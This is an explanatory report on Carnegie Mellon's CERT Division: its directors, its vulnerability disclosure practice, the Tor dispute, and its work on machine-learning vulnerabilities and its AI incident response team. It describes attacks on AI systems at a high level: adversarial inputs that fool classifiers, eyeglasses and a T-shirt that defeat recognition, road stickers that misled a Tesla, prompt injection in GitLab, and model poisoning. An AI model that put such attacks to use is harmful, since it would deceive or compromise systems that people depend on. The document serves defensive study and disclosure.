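# Carnegie Mellon's CERT Division: its leaders and their work on AI vulnerabilities

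## The CERT Division, its directors and the disclosure process

The CERT Division is the cybersecurity arm of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre that Carnegie Mellon University runs in Pittsburgh for the US Department of Defense. Its best-known part is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which since 1988 has taken in reports of security defects in software, brought them to the companies that can fix them, and then published advisories. More recently, its staff have tried to apply the same process to machine-learning systems, where people often disagree about what counts as a defect and who could repair it.

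The SEI dates from 1984, when the university won a Defense Department contract for a centre on software research, according to CyberScoop's *Bobbie Stempfley will lead Carnegie Mellon CERT*. It is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), meaning that an outside organisation, in this case the university, runs it for the government. In a 2026 advertisement for a new SEI director, Carnegie Mellon put the staff at about 553, in three divisions: artificial intelligence, software engineering and CERT. CERT/CC is one team within the CERT Division, whose other staff analyse malicious code, study insider threats and train cybersecurity workers, among other things.

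CERT once stood for Computer Emergency Response Team. It is now a trademark of Carnegie Mellon, which licenses it to independent teams in other countries. US-CERT, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up with Carnegie Mellon's help in 2003, was a government body separate from the CERT Division.

Most of the SEI's money comes from the Defense Department, which the government now also calls the Department of War. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Paul Nielsen to Conclude Over Two Decades of Guiding the SEI's Growth*, the department recently renewed the university's contract for another five years. The SEI's annual funding more than tripled under Nielsen, its outgoing director, and it received nearly $3 billion in total during his tenure, some of it from other federal agencies and industry. Manion (2018) told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* that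 the SEI was the only FFRDC sponsored by the Defense Department with authority to work with organisations outside the department. CERT/CC could hardly function without that authority, since private companies and volunteer projects write most of the software it deals with.

The Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in November 1988, prompted the founding of CERT/CC. *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia* (2003) calls the worm the first computer security incident to make headline news. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had the SEI set up a response centre, which opened within two weeks. Its charter went beyond emergencies. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) summarises the centre's role as helping experts communicate, acting as a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities,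 keeping close ties with research, and serving as a model for other response teams.

### The directors

Richard Pethia ran the organisation for its first 28 years, from 1988 to 2016. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, lists him as a former director of engineering at Decision Data Computer Company and, before the SEI, a manager of operating systems development at Modular Computer Corporation. His titles changed as the organisation grew. From 1995 he managed a "Networked Systems Survivability Program" that contained CERT/CC, and in 2003 he testified as CERT/CC's director. The CERT Division counts him as its director for all 28 years and credits him with turning a small incident-response group into a research organisation of more than 200 people.

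Pethia testified regularly before Congress, on trends in internet security incidents in 1996, the Melissa virus in 1999, and viruses and worms in 2003. eWeek reported him as saying that developers were not adequately applying what they had learned about the sources of vulnerabilities, and that the government should consider "code integrity" clauses in its contracts to hold vendors responsible for defects. This was a bold proposal, because CERT/CC depends on vendors' goodwill and has no other leverage over them. Other critics complained that CERT/CC sometimes issued advisories long after attackers had begun to exploit a defect, and with too little technical detail.

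Pethia's successor, Edward "Ned" Deets, lasted about six weeks. *Personal Mention* (2017), in the 2 February issue of the university's newsletter, The Piper, introduced him as the new director after Pethia's retirement. Deets was a retired rear admiral whose last command was the Naval Network Warfare Command. He had been at the SEI since 2012, first as a deputy director of CERT and then as founding head of the Software Solutions Division. American Security Today's *Fmr Rear Adm Deets, CMU’s Cyber Division New Director (Learn More)* carried his remarks about responding to immediate threats and anticipating future ones. By 18 March the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette had reported his departure. That story survives as a headline in Cyware's *Director of CMU's CERT Cybersecurity Team Leaves* (2017).

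Roberta "Bobbie" Stempfley followed on 13 June 2017. She came from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit government contractor, where she directed cyber strategy implementation. Before that, she had been acting assistant secretary for cybersecurity and communications at DHS, and had founded and led the Defense Department's computer emergency response team. According to the university's account in *Stempfley Named Director of Software Engineering Institute's CERT Division* (Lynch, 2017), her job was to lead the division, coordinate with researchers across the campus, and deal with risks to critical infrastructure. In her own statement, Stempfley emphasized foreseeing threats as well as reacting to them, and keeping critical government programs secure.

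The Software Engineering Institute (2021) announced Gregory Touhill as the division's director on 19 April 2021. A retired Air Force brigadier general, he had worked at DHS in the same cybersecurity office as Stempfley, and President Obama had made him the first chief information security officer of the US federal government. He came to the SEI from Appgate Federal, a security company serving government agencies, where he was president. Nielsen described Touhill's task as securing the nation's critical infrastructure, much as he had described Stempfley's. Soon afterwards, Touhill told Federal News Network that he wanted the division to solve problems before they became emergencies, through secure coding, risk assessment and attention to the software supply chain. Under him, the SEI set up a response team for AI systems in 2023.

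The university and the SEI named no interim head when they announced these appointments, either for the spring of 2017 or for the time before Touhill arrived. The Potomac Officers Club's *Gregory Touhill* lists him as still director in mid-2026, and no successor appears to have been announced since. The Software Engineering Institute's *Carnegie Mellon University Names Jason Brown Next Director and CEO* (2026), dated 2 November, reports that Brown is to succeed Nielsen as head of the whole institute.

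The division's director is an executive who answers to the SEI's director, who answers to the university's vice president for research. The division's director does not handle vulnerability reports, and staff below that level decide how each case is handled. In 2018 Art Manion managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, and he, not Stempfley, went to the Senate to explain disclosure practice. More recently, vulnerability analysis has come under Lauren McIlvenny, technical director of the division's Threat Analysis directorate and head of its AI response team, according to NACD's *Lauren McIllvany* (the page's title misspells her name). Individual analysts write and sign the advisories. The advisories and guides are therefore better evidence of what CERT/CC does than a director's statements about AI, which indicate where the division wants to go.

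### From report to public note

The 2017 guide by Householder, Wassermann, Manion and Chris King is the fullest account of that practice. It defines vulnerabilities as "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The definition does not mention code. A policy here is any rule, written or assumed, about who may do what with a system.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the process of gathering reports from the people who find vulnerabilities, sharing them with those who can act, and then telling the public about the defect and its remedies. Householder and colleagues reduce it to two questions that each participant keeps asking: what should I do with this information, and who else should I tell? The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "no one". Participants keep the vulnerability private at first because a public warning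 without a remedy helps attackers more than users, but they eventually publish it because users have to know about a fix before they can install it.

A case from 2026 shows the steps. Tomas Illuminati, a security researcher, found that a number of programs on Apple computers mishandled file names that can be spelled in more than one way. Apple's file system treats some different spellings as the same name. For instance, an accented letter can be stored as one character or as a plain letter followed by an accent, and "ß" can match "ss". Many programs compare names byte by byte, so they treat these spellings as different names. A rule that bars a program from a certain file can therefore fail when the program uses another spelling of the file's name. In the worst cases, an attacker with access to the machine could overwrite files or run code.

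Analysts triage a report like this by checking that the defect is real, judging how serious it is and working out whose products have it. The last step was the hard one here, because Apple's software behaviour triggered the problem but the faulty comparisons were in other people's software. CERT/CC ended up listing Apple as not affected. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026) gives the dates of contact as 20 May for Apple, 27 May for the Apache projects, 10 June for the Dart programming language and 26 June for the makers of Deno, a system for running JavaScript. CERT/CC has a web platform for this kind of work, VINCE, where finders, vendors and coordinators can discuss a case in private.

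The next stage is the embargo, during which everyone who knows about the defect agrees to keep it secret while the vendors prepare fixes. CERT/CC published on 16 November, 180 days after it first wrote to Apple. That is a long time for CERT/CC, which has usually published 45 days after its first attempt at contact when a vendor refuses to act or cannot be reached.

The defects also received identifiers during this process. A CVE ID, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, is the standard public label for a single vulnerability, so that a vendor's patch, a scanner's alert and a news story can all refer to the same thing. Only CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which include CERT/CC, may assign one. CERT/CC's public advisory, called a vulnerability note, has a number in CERT/CC's own series, in this case VU#604762. The note covers four CVE IDs, one each for HashiCorp's go-slug,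 Deno, libarchive and the Python tool setuptools. CERT/CC labelled the mistake they had in common with a number from its own series, VU#604762.8, because the CVE system labels vulnerabilities and a general type of mistake is classed as a weakness. CERT/CC can also write a note about a problem that has no CVE ID, as it did in 2020 in its first note on machine learning.

One project rejected the finding. The maintainers of Apache Commons replied that their library would be unsafe only if other developers used it in a particular way, and that the fault would then lie in those developers' code. They offered to help build a feature that would do the job correctly. CERT/CC printed the reply in the note and left the project's status as "unknown". It could do little else, because it has no legal power over vendors and can influence them only through the prospect of publication and its advice to users.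 In 2004 it advised people to "use a different browser" because of a defect in the most popular one, and Householder and colleagues recall that even this was controversial. They add that the same advice about a phone, a car or a bank would be far harder to follow.

### When many vendors share a defect

A coordinator is often unnecessary when a vulnerability has one finder and one vendor. In 2018, Manion called that kind of disclosure "largely a solved problem" but said disclosure among many vendors was unsolved. The Deno defect in the file-name case gives his first claim a little support, since it went through GitHub's advisory system and the finder without involving CERT/CC.

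Disclosure is difficult because vendors build products out of other vendors' components, so a defect in one library can reach hundreds of products whose makers have never heard of the person who found it. Manion distinguished horizontal supply chains, in which many vendors must each write their own fix, from vertical ones, in which a single vendor writes the fix and the others must then update their products. In both cases, the first vendor to publish exposes the customers of vendors that are not ready. A coordinator knows whom to contact, can reach vendors that compete with one another, and can propose a common publication date. Sometimes it must also leave out a vendor whose own policy would force early publication.

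Manion's example was Meltdown and Spectre, a set of defects in processors from Intel, AMD and Arm that let one program read memory belonging to another. Researchers reported them in June 2017. The large vendors ran the disclosure themselves, without involving CERT/CC, and kept the defects secret for about six months. The defects became public in January 2018, about a week before the planned date. Many organisations were unprepared, and several hurried updates caused new problems, such as stopping some AMD computers from starting and letting any user read protected memory on older versions of Windows.

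Manion was a coordinator himself, so it was natural for him to think that the vendors should have called one, and his testimony should be read with that in mind. But he also judged the vendors' process "reasonably successful", and he acknowledged that CERT/CC's approach makes leaks more likely because it tells more people in advance. He knew of a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, and thought the balance was right. He did not want CERT/CC to handle everything. He said a single global coordinator would not scale, and he preferred a loose network of coordinators in different countries.

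### The Tor dispute

The disclosure process depends on trust. A finder who reports to CERT/CC gives details of an unfixed defect to an organization funded by the US military. Those details are valuable to intelligence agencies and police. In its 2026 advertisement, Carnegie Mellon asked for a director who would make the SEI the Defense Department's "go-to partner" and also protect the SEI's neutrality, but it didn't explain what should happen if those goals conflict.

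In 2014 CERT's research seemed to conflict with its job of reporting defects to the people who can fix them. Its researchers found a way to identify some users of Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through a series of volunteers' computers. That July the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten publicly asked why CERT researchers were attacking Tor at all. By his account, CERT had withheld the defect from Tor's developers and the public. That autumn the FBI took down Silk Road 2.0, an online drug market that relied on Tor, along with numerous other sites, and at least 17 people were arrested.

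Press reports described court documents showing that a university had helped the FBI. In November 2015, the Tor Project's director, Roger Dingledine, went further and wrote that the FBI had paid Carnegie Mellon researchers, reportedly $1 million, to attack Tor's users in bulk and then search the results for suspects. He also questioned whether anyone had obtained a warrant. The FBI called the payment claim inaccurate. The university replied that it sometimes receives subpoenas for information about its research, that it obeys lawful ones, and that it "receives no funding for its compliance". It did not say who had paid for the research.

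In February 2016, the federal judge in Seattle hearing the case against Brian Farrell, who was accused of helping to run Silk Road 2.0, wrote that the SEI had identified Farrell's internet address during research on Tor. The judge added that the Defense Department had funded the research and that investigators had obtained the address by subpoena. This supports the university's account of the subpoena but not the story of an FBI payment. It also confirms that SEI staff used military funding to collect identifying data about people on a live network, which was what most troubled Felten. No one has publicly explained how the FBI learned that there was anything to subpoena.

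The case is weaker evidence against CERT/CC than it first appears, because the SEI's own researchers had found the Tor defect and no outside finder had entrusted it to the coordination team. A subpoena would also bind a vendor in the United States, or a coordinator there with no defence funding. The affair does undermine any claim that the parent institution always puts repair first. CERT/CC can fairly claim to be neutral between vendors, because it sells no competing product and publishes the objections of those who disagree with it. Its neutrality between the US government and everyone else is much harder to defend, as Manion's own advice shows. He thought the processor makers should have warned the US government, and possibly others, before they told the public. Vendors had resisted on grounds of fairness, since governments are their customers and regulators, and Manion left open which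 governments should be told.

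## What counts as a vulnerability in a machine-learning system

Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody owns the defective product and can repair it. On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, VU#425163, about a defect in something nobody owns, a mathematical method for training machine-learning systems. In it, Allen Householder, Jonathan Spring, Nathan VanHoudnos and Oren Wright warned that an attacker who can influence such a system's inputs can make it misclassify them. Later that year, three of them and April Galyardt examined what would follow if the security profession gave problems like this CVE IDs. They did not settle whether it should, and the people who run the CVE system have only partly settled the question since.

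### The note on gradient descent

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph turned into a list of numbers x, and gives it a label y, such as "stop sign". A neural network does this with a function that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, developers pick a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's answers are, and look for the parameters that minimize the average loss. Finding the best parameters usually takes too much computation, so developers commonly use gradient descent. It changes the parameters a little at a time, in the direction that reduces the loss, until they are good enough.

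According to CERT/CC, for any input x that a network trained this way labels y, an attacker can find a second input x′, closer to x than some arbitrary distance ε, that the network gives a quite different label y′. This claim is too strong if it means every distance, however small. Ordinary neural networks are continuous functions, so an input that is not exactly on the border between two labels has a small region around it where the label stays the same. The practical worry is that this region is often so small that a person can't tell x from an x′ just outside it.

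The note has three examples. An attacker can make speech recognition transcribe an audio clip of their choice as any text they like. Someone wearing specially made eyeglass frames can make facial recognition identify them as another person of their choice. In March 2019, researchers on a closed course used stickers on the road to make a Tesla on autopilot change lanes, and in January 2020 others showed similar attacks using images that could be projected from a drone. The attacker needs some information about the training data, the model or its results, and seconds to weeks of computing on ordinary machines.

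CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution and recommended combining two partial defences. In adversarial training, developers generate misleading inputs and include them in the training data, which makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee protection. Defence in depth adds ordinary protections around the model so that an attacker has less chance to reach it and a wrong answer does less damage. In the note, CERT/CC also dismissed two other proposals, cleaning up inputs beforehand and hiding the gradient of the loss, because they fail once the attacker knows about them.

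CERT/CC did not notify any vendors, reasoning that the advisory described no particular instance of the problem. A list of vendors would have been hard to compile anyway, because companies tend not to say which algorithms they use. CERT/CC also left the advisory's severity fields blank.

### What a CVE ID would change

In October 2020, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues took up the question at the New Security Paradigms Workshop. Spring and Householder worked at CERT/CC, and their co-authors Galyardt and VanHoudnos worked elsewhere in the SEI. Their paper, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, is a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE IDs. By "flaw" they meant a vulnerability in CERT/CC's sense, a narrower meaning than later writers on AI have given the word.

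The label matters because security departments organise their work around it. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only entries with CVE IDs, and federal agencies under orders to patch all "known" vulnerabilities usually take that to mean the ones in the database. Commercial scanners identify a program's version and look up the CVE IDs attached to it. A problem that machine-learning researchers have known about for years can therefore be missing from a security team's list of problems to deal with.

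Spring and colleagues sorted vulnerabilities into four levels, from the most specific to the most abstract:

- Configuration: the software is sound but someone has set it up badly, for example by letting every user of a Linux machine alter its system programs.
- Implementation: a product's code contains a mistake, such as a memory error in the machine-learning library TensorFlow.
- Protocol: an agreed way of communicating is itself unsafe, so every program that follows it is unsafe too. This has happened with TLS, which encrypts web traffic.
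- Algorithm: the fault is in the mathematical procedure underneath. MD5, a method of computing short fingerprints of files, has this problem because attackers can make two different files with the same fingerprint.

CVE IDs normally go to vulnerabilities at the implementation and protocol levels. In the slides for a 2021 talk, also titled *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, the four listed configuration errors among the things that do not get a CVE ID. Algorithms were not in that list or in the list of things that do. MD5 has a CVE ID, which is a precedent for algorithms, but the last algorithm-level case the four could think of was from 2008. VU#425163 belongs at the algorithm level.

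They then went through the six vulnerability management services in a framework from FIRST, an international association of response teams: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. Discovery would change least. Researchers would carry on as before, but the people who wrote more than 1,900 papers on attacking and defending machine learning would now count as vulnerability finders. That group has grown a lot. In a presentation for NIST, the US standards agency, Vassilev reported a search that found more than 11,354 articles between 2021 and July 2024, though the two counts come from different searches.

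The difficulties begin after a vulnerability is discovered. Analysts receiving reports would need new skills and a usable way of ranking severity. An organisation checking whether it was affected would find that few inventories record which algorithms are in which products, and vendors might refuse to tell it on intellectual-property grounds. A coordinator would have no list of companies to contact. Scanners probably could not detect vulnerable systems, and their owners would have no patch to install. Owners could still limit who can reach a system, or decide that it isn't worth the risk. Spring and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody might ever match the vulnerability IDs to systems in use, and that the IDs might have no practical effect.

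Spring and colleagues thought that security researchers and researchers who attack machine-learning models would almost certainly clash over disclosure, but they did not predict how the conflict would end. Security researchers generally accept an embargo, while those who attack models usually publish at once, without warning anyone who develops or uses the algorithm. Spring and colleagues called this a "zero notification paradigm". If a CNA gave an ID to a defect in a widely used algorithm on the day the paper appeared, companies that depend on the algorithm would learn of the defect at the same time as attackers.

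Immediate publication is easier to defend for flaws in algorithms than for flaws in most software, because an embargo is of little use when nobody knows how to write a fix. Waiting is easier to justify when the flaw is in one company's model, because the company can retrain the model or warn its customers. Even then, Spring and colleagues were unsure that academics, who are under pressure to publish quickly, would wait. They saw a hopeful sign in OpenAI's decision to release its language model GPT-2 in stages over six months. But OpenAI was holding back its own product, which is weak evidence that researchers would hold back findings about someone else's.

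### The adversarial T-shirt

In the second thought experiment, Spring and colleagues assigned the ID to a trained model instead of the algorithm behind it. Another research group had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, two popular systems that detect people in images. Spring's group invented an identifier, "CVE-tee", for publicly available copies of the two models trained on COCO, a standard collection of images.

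A trained model is much more like a product than gradient descent is. It is a file with a version, and people may use it for years. YOLOv2, for example, had been available since 2016. Advice about a trained model can also be more specific. The operator of a guarded site could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. A real example may be CVE-2019-8760, a vulnerability in Face ID that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". The usual process worked in that case because there was one owner, one product and a fix.

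Most public models are harder to assign IDs to. Faster R-CNN began as one research group's code, but other people have since written several versions, and it is unclear which of them should share an ID. Researchers might also see a CVE ID as a mark against their work and stop releasing their models. Spring and colleagues wrote that an attacker who knew a model's defences could fool any trained model then in existence, which implies that every release should have an open CVE ID. Yet they expected at most several hundred such IDs a year, compared with about 20,000 for everything else in 2019. These claims are hard to reconcile unless CNAs would assign IDs only to the best-known models.

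### A severity score of 10.0

Analysts commonly rate incoming reports with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which measures technical severity from 0 to 10. Under its instructions, analysts should assume a "reasonable worst case". Spring and colleagues tried version 3.1 on VU#425163. The weights below are the ones CVSS assigns to their choices.

| Metric | Choice | Reason | Weight |
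|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker can send inputs remotely | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | Software can automate the attack | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | No user has to do anything | 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed | Fooling the model alters what the car or robot around it does | Selects the formula |
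| Confidentiality loss | None | Left out for the sake of argument | 0 |
| Integrity loss | High | The model gives wrong answers | 0.56 |
| Availability loss | High | A misled car could crash | 0.56 |

The first four weights give an exploitability score of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89. The three losses combine as 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.8064. When the scope has changed, CVSS converts that number into an impact score:

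7.52 × (0.8064 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.8064 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 5.76

It then adds the two scores and multiplies the sum by 1.08, which gives about 10.4. The scale stops at 10, so the final score is 10.0. If the scope were unchanged, the score would still be 9.1, which counts as critical.

Spring and colleagues thought 10.0 was probably unreasonable and suspected that CVSS was at fault. The arithmetic supports them, because the score depends on the use the analyst has in mind. An algorithm can be inside almost anything, so the worst case has no obvious limit, and the high availability loss in the table comes entirely from imagining the network in a car. If the same kind of network sorted holiday photographs, a wrong label would do slight harm to integrity and affect nothing else, and the same flaw would score 5.3. Spring and colleagues added that people had already complained about how CVSS handles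 industrial control systems, medical devices and robots. Spring had a stake in this, as the lead author of a rival scheme that ranks vulnerabilities by the needs of whoever has to act on them.

### The case for an ID, and the analysts' objections

The rules for assigning CVE IDs leave much to each CNA's discretion. The version that Spring and colleagues used, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020), had taken effect two weeks before CERT/CC published the note. Their argument goes like this:

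1. An issue should count as a vulnerability if it violates a product's security policy. Anyone who uses a classifier accepts some rate of error, and an attacker who feeds it misleading inputs pushes the errors above that rate.
2. If a shared method has no secure way of being used, one ID covers every product that uses it. Nobody knows a secure way to train a model by gradient descent. Computer arithmetic with decimals also has known errors, but programmers know how to avoid them, so there each faulty product gets its own ID.
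3. CERT/CC may assign IDs in connection with its work as a coordinator, and this issue falls within that work.
4. The issue is public, it has no ID yet, and gradient descent is available to everyone.
5. A CNA must decide by these rules alone.

It follows that VU#425163 "deserves a CVE ID". The first premise is the weakest, because an acceptable error rate is a statistical policy, and Spring and colleagues admitted that security analysts can find such policies hard to reason about. They also could not use the simplest test in the rules, under which an issue is a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one. The third premise is a little generous too, since CERT/CC had contacted no vendors about the note.

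Several people in the discussion, which included CERT/CC's analysts, were not persuaded. Nobody owns gradient descent, so there is no one to take responsibility for it. Models also differ in how far attackers can control their inputs, and finding a network trained this way in a product does not show that anyone can exploit it. Many organisations also require prompt fixes for everything with a CVE ID, and the only known remedy was defence in depth. An ID would have put those organisations in breach of their own policies for an unknown length of time.

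Many of the analysts preferred to call the problem a weakness and leave it to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list from MITRE, which also runs the CVE programme day to day. A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a particular product. For example, CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists a vulnerability in several version ranges of GitLab, a platform for software developers. It let an attacker extract a private discussion by prompt injection, which uses text that an AI model wrongly processes as instructions. The vulnerability has a CVSS score of 6.4, and GitLab could fix it by releasing new versions. The underlying weakness, CWE-1427, is the failure to neutralise such text, and many other products may have it.

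The analysts seem to have had the stronger argument about the algorithm. A security team can act on a report about a particular version of GitLab, but it can do very little with the information that gradient descent is unsafe. By 2020 the CWE list also had an entry, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. The objections are weaker in the T-shirt case, where there is a file to identify and specific advice to give. Spring and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

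### Since 2020

The rules have changed, mostly in favour of assigning CVE IDs. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, include CERT/CC's wording about violations of a security policy in the definition of a vulnerability. A CNA may no longer base its decision solely on a product's use of AI. It should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists, which addresses one of the analysts' objections, at least on paper. A CNA that cannot decide after an honest effort should assign the ID.

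Two other rules support the opposite conclusion. Every CVE record must name at least one affected product, and it is hard to see which product to name for a method that nobody owns. Bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique also does not normally count as a vulnerability, which might rule out a person-detector's failure to detect someone in a patterned shirt. There is an exception for techniques that are "fundamentally ineffective", but it is debatable whether adversarial examples show that.

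Most AI-related CVE IDs go to ordinary software defects. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents, some of which checked the others' work, to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57%, or roughly 2,000, involved AI. Two thirds of those were conventional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, meaning the software and components from which developers build AI systems. Attacks on the behaviour of AI itself made up 0.52% of all entries, or nearly 700, though Maugeri found more disclosure of them from 2024 onwards. These figures are approximate because CVE entries are often terse, and Maugeri recommends adding the full advisories in future work.

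The totals also depend heavily on what counts as AI. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* includes 3,127 CVE IDs for graphics processors and other AI hardware in its count for 2018 to 2025. These are 51.4% of its total, which must be about 6,000. Most of the hardware entries concern memory errors in software such as drivers, a familiar kind of flaw that CERT/CC would have known how to handle in 1988.

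Many problems never enter the CVE system. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 security-related discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, and found that fewer than 0.1% had CVE IDs. Not every discussion needs one, since it may concern a question, a duplicate or a mistake, but the figure suggests that anyone who studies AI security through CVE entries alone will miss a great deal.

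The chip company NVIDIA has published the fullest case against assigning CVE IDs to models. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a model to a database. When an attacker extracts data through a badly written website, the database has worked as designed and the fault is in the website. Likewise, NVIDIA argues, a model fooled by an adversarial input is working as trained, and the application should have controlled who could query it. It also argues that an ID for one model would add no information, because attackers can fool all models. NVIDIA makes an exception for models deliberately poisoned during training, because the hidden behaviour is then specific to one file.

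The point about usefulness is good and resembles what CERT/CC's analysts said in 2020. The point about working as intended is less convincing, because MD5 also works exactly as its designers specified and has a CVE ID. NVIDIA gives the CVE definition as a weakness that violates a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability, but the current rules also include CERT/CC's broader wording, under which a design decision can be a vulnerability.

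The programme's own experts have not agreed either. In January 2025 the AI working group told the CVE Board (2025) that a survey of its members on which AI cases should get an ID had produced "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most issues arise in applications rather than models, which is close to NVIDIA's view. They also record a discussion of the need for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses.

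The list of weaknesses has grown since 2020. Spring and colleagues knew of only one then, and thought a published list of ways that machine learning can fail implied at least ten more. In April 2026, MITRE added a category called *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, which has four entries, including CWE-1039 and the one for prompt injection. MITRE says it is still difficult to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible, partly because researchers have concentrated on the attacks.

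## The AI Security Incident Response Team and its cases

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) set up the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) to deal with whatever AI problems people reported, well before the CVE programme had decided which ones should get an ID. The team was partly operating in August 2023 and fully operating from October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The SEI announced it on 28 November. The team took on both incidents, which are events that harm or endanger somebody's system, and vulnerabilities, which can remain in a product for years without anyone exploiting them.

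Infosecurity Magazine described the team's focus as AI systems that defence and national security organisations use or take an interest in. Carnegie Mellon University's official announcement, *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, gave a broader scope, from "commerce and lifestyle platforms" to critical infrastructure, with defence and national security among the top priorities. The public cases fit the broader description better, since they concern consumer chatbots, open-source libraries and graphics chips. People who found vulnerabilities were to report them through the form that CERT/CC already had for other software. The team was also supposed to help build the response capabilities called for in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

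Touhill and McIlvenny described the team at the 2024 RSA Conference, a large security industry meeting. They had modelled it on an ordinary computer security response team. It had four components: an incident response element, tools for discovering vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them, and a "situational awareness" service for keeping track of what is going on. The team lead had to be able to explain technical findings to the people affected. The other members were system and database administrators, network engineers, machine-learning practitioners and threat intelligence researchers, and specialists from the university and outside partners joined as needed. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of this structure to change.

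McIlvenny heads both AISIRT and the Threat Analysis directorate. According to NACD, she was a senior data scientist and supervisor at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. There she led projects on asymmetric threats, in which a weaker opponent uses unconventional methods against a stronger one, and developed ways of analysing free text to detect such activity sooner or predict it.

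### Are AI vulnerabilities cyber vulnerabilities?

Touhill said when the team was launched that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", and he and McIlvenny listed this first among the lessons they presented at the RSA Conference. If this is right, the existing system of coordinators, embargoes and advisories can handle AI vulnerabilities without a separate one being built. Touhill gave his reasons in Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*.

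He based his argument partly on the AI reports reaching CERT, which mirrored what it had seen over more than 30 years, including attacks on supply chains, hardware and software, and scans by people trying to learn how a system was built. Outsiders could not check this because all the reports were still under embargo. The sample was probably skewed as well. People who write to CERT/CC usually think they have found a security vulnerability, while many of those who attack models for research publish a paper instead, as Spring and colleagues had pointed out in 2020.

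Touhill also argued that AI is still software. Models run as programs, and their frameworks use familiar techniques on a much larger scale. This explains why AI systems have so many ordinary bugs, but it doesn't follow that a trained model's faults are like bugs. A programmer can often fix a bug by finding the faulty line and changing it, but nobody wrote a model's parameters line by line. A developer has to retrain the model or put filters around it, and either may leave much of the problem in place.

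His third reason was that some AI developers, in a race to market, were neglecting established software engineering practices and causing their own security problems. This is the best supported of the three. Maugeri's count of CVE entries supports it, although one would expect to find conventional vulnerabilities in the CVE list anyway. Two of the lessons from the RSA Conference follow from it. AI developers need training in secure development, and testers should attack AI systems throughout their development to find serious weaknesses early.

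The claim also depends on how broadly one defines "AI vulnerability." At the conference, McIlvenny included traditional software vulnerabilities, weaknesses to adversarial machine learning, and flaws that lead to joint cyber-AI attacks. The Software Engineering Institute's *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT* (2024), a podcast with McIlvenny, divides them in much the same way. The claim is true by definition for traditional software vulnerabilities, but many of CERT/CC's analysts disputed it for adversarial machine learning in 2020, when they wanted to call the gradient-descent problem a weakness.

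Touhill thought the commonality was "much greater than the differences", but he conceded there were quite a few. AI systems often run across several companies' clouds, take in far more data than ordinary systems, and mix several programming languages. As a result, he said, it is extremely difficult to tell an attack from a defect. This makes it hard for a response team to decide whether to hunt for an intruder or ask a developer for a repair.

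He overstated the difficulty when he added that a problem in generative AI can never quite be replicated, because the model is learning and its data is changing. Most chatbots' parameters stay fixed between updates. Their answers vary mainly because the software picks words partly at random and the company can alter the service without notice. CERT/CC's analysts later reproduced a fault in ChatGPT several times in a row.

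At the RSA Conference, Touhill and McIlvenny also acknowledged that the complexity of AI systems makes triage and troubleshooting harder, and that the tools for finding vulnerabilities "aren't there yet". Touhill said that questions about AI security "still greatly outnumber answers". He and McIlvenny had no settled answer on what standard of care a developer or user of AI owes, or on what a company should do when its intellectual property leaks into someone else's model.

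These admissions are compatible with a modest version of the claim, that CERT/CC should accept AI reports and put them through its usual process. Touhill seems to have meant something like this, since he said at the same time that CERT needed to rethink incident response for AI. The admissions count against the stronger version, that the process will work as well for AI as for other software, because triage in particular depends on analysts being able to work out what went wrong.

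### Libraries and graphics chips

CERT/CC's published notes allow a better test, but they appear under CERT/CC's name, so it is hard to tell how much AISIRT contributed to each.

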